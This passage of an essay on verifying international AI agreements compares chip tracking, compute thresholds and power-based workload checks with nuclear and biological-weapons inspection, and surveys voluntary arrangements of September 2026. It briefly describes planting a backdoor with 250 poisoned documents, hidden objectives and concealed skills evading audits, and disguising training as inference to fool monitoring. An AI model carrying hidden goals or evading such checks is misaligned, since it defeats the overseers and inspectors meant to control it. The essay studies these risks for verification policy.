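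*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, on which Baker was also lead author, describes six kinds of check. The three technical ones are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle provide separate evidence, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once. The report says that the methods based on people could start fairly soon, but that states could probably get around the technical ones until there is substantial progress.

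All of this depends on finding the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Those chips are not necessarily in secret data centers, just as Iraq's missing growth medium was not necessarily in fermenters, but they limit how sure anyone can be.

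How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Developers measure training in arithmetic operations. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, four would prohibit training above a certain total, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table combines their descriptions of facilities with a rough calculation. It counts chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 and assumes that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its rated speed:

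time needed = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

| Chips | Power | What an outsider might see | Time for 10²⁴ | Time for 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container | 290 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A large cooling plant, unusual for the building's size | 3 days | 8 years |
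| 100,000 | 100 MW | A site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 290 days |

If an agreement limited training to 10²⁷ operations, breaking it would take a facility that satellites would probably notice, so the nuclear comparison works well. If the limit were 10²⁴, 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed it within a month. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searched satellite images for data centers. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. The draft superintelligence treaty sets its limit at 10²⁴ and would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, which no satellite could pick out.

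Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say that nobody could rule out the existence of a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state were actively hiding it. Better algorithms need less computation to reach the same ability, so a limit on computation that was safe this year might have to be lower in a few years. AI would then become more like biology, with many small sites that look innocent from outside.

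### What a count of computation leaves out

Even perfect accounting for chips would show how much computing someone did but not its purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that a limit on training computation is a proxy. Ideally an agreement would restrict dangerous development directly, but researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write such a rule.

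The accounts would also contain errors. Inspectors could compare what a data center's chips were capable of with the work its owner declared:

computation available = declared work + idle time + unexplained remainder

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for all but 5 percent of a year's computation. At the speed assumed above, the unexplained 5 percent is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 60 times the lowest proposed threshold for a prohibition. Even a gap this small could hide a serious violation, or it could be a measurement error.

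Researchers have started to test whether physical measurements can narrow that gap. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current that an Nvidia chip draws while it trains models, answers requests or does other work. In some recordings, the researcher hid training inside work declared as answering requests. If the method proves reliable, it could catch an owner who lies about the type of work. But it cannot show whether a model is being trained to repair software or to attack it, because the two kinds of training look much alike.

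A hidden objective would be even harder to detect this way. In Anthropic's experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and adding that many to a training set of millions would make no visible difference to the computation needed. Fujimoto and Benz describe how nuclear inspectors, by contrast, used neutron readings under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. AI has no comparable instrument whose readings experts on both sides would accept.

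Some restrictions would be difficult to check even if every large data center were monitored. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers one example, limits on research into better algorithms. Monitoring could stop a developer from using a forbidden algorithm on known chips, but not from discovering it in a small secret data center. A test tube of a new strain would have posed a similar problem for the BWC, because the most important work may need very little space.

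Defenders of the nuclear model have a good answer to part of this objection. Besides counting chips, the proposals in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would establish which model, data and code ran on them, so a developer could not submit a harmless copy for audit. But the auditors would still have to find any concealed skills or hidden objectives in the model.

The nuclear model is therefore the better guide for an agreement that limits the size of training runs, at least while dangerous models still need large runs. The BWC is the closer precedent for an agreement that permits a model for some purposes and forbids it for others. A treaty might combine the two by using chip records to find out which models exist and where they run, then audits and interviews to find out what they are for. The chip records would give inspectors the baseline declaration they never had in Russia.

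### The arrangements of September 2026

Three arrangements took shape in September 2026, and by early October each was only a few weeks old. None of them is a treaty.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and committed his company to hosting embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators who work inside a company could solve the problem of advance notice, because they are always there and the company cannot prepare for their arrival. They could also hear from staff who would not speak to a stranger. But their powers come from the company, which can decide what they see and presumably can end the arrangement. They have no right to enter anyone else's laboratory, and a foreign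 government would have to trust their account of what they found.

On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The BWC has never had an outside auditor, but the accord is legally unenforceable, so a company that broke its promise and withheld a document from its auditor would not be breaking the law. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On October 4 he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Gizmodo, 2026).

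The third arrangement is between governments. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This arrangement is closest to the BWC's Article V, under which parties promise to consult when problems arise. It does not let either government look inside the other's data centers. Even consultation can fail when it is most needed. Shoker and colleagues recall that in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defense secretary.

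Weak arrangements can grow into strong ones. Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. Inspectors checked research reactors before they checked whole nuclear industries, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The BWC's history is less encouraging. Its parties agreed in 1986 to make yearly declarations as a modest first step, but forty years later no outside body checks them.
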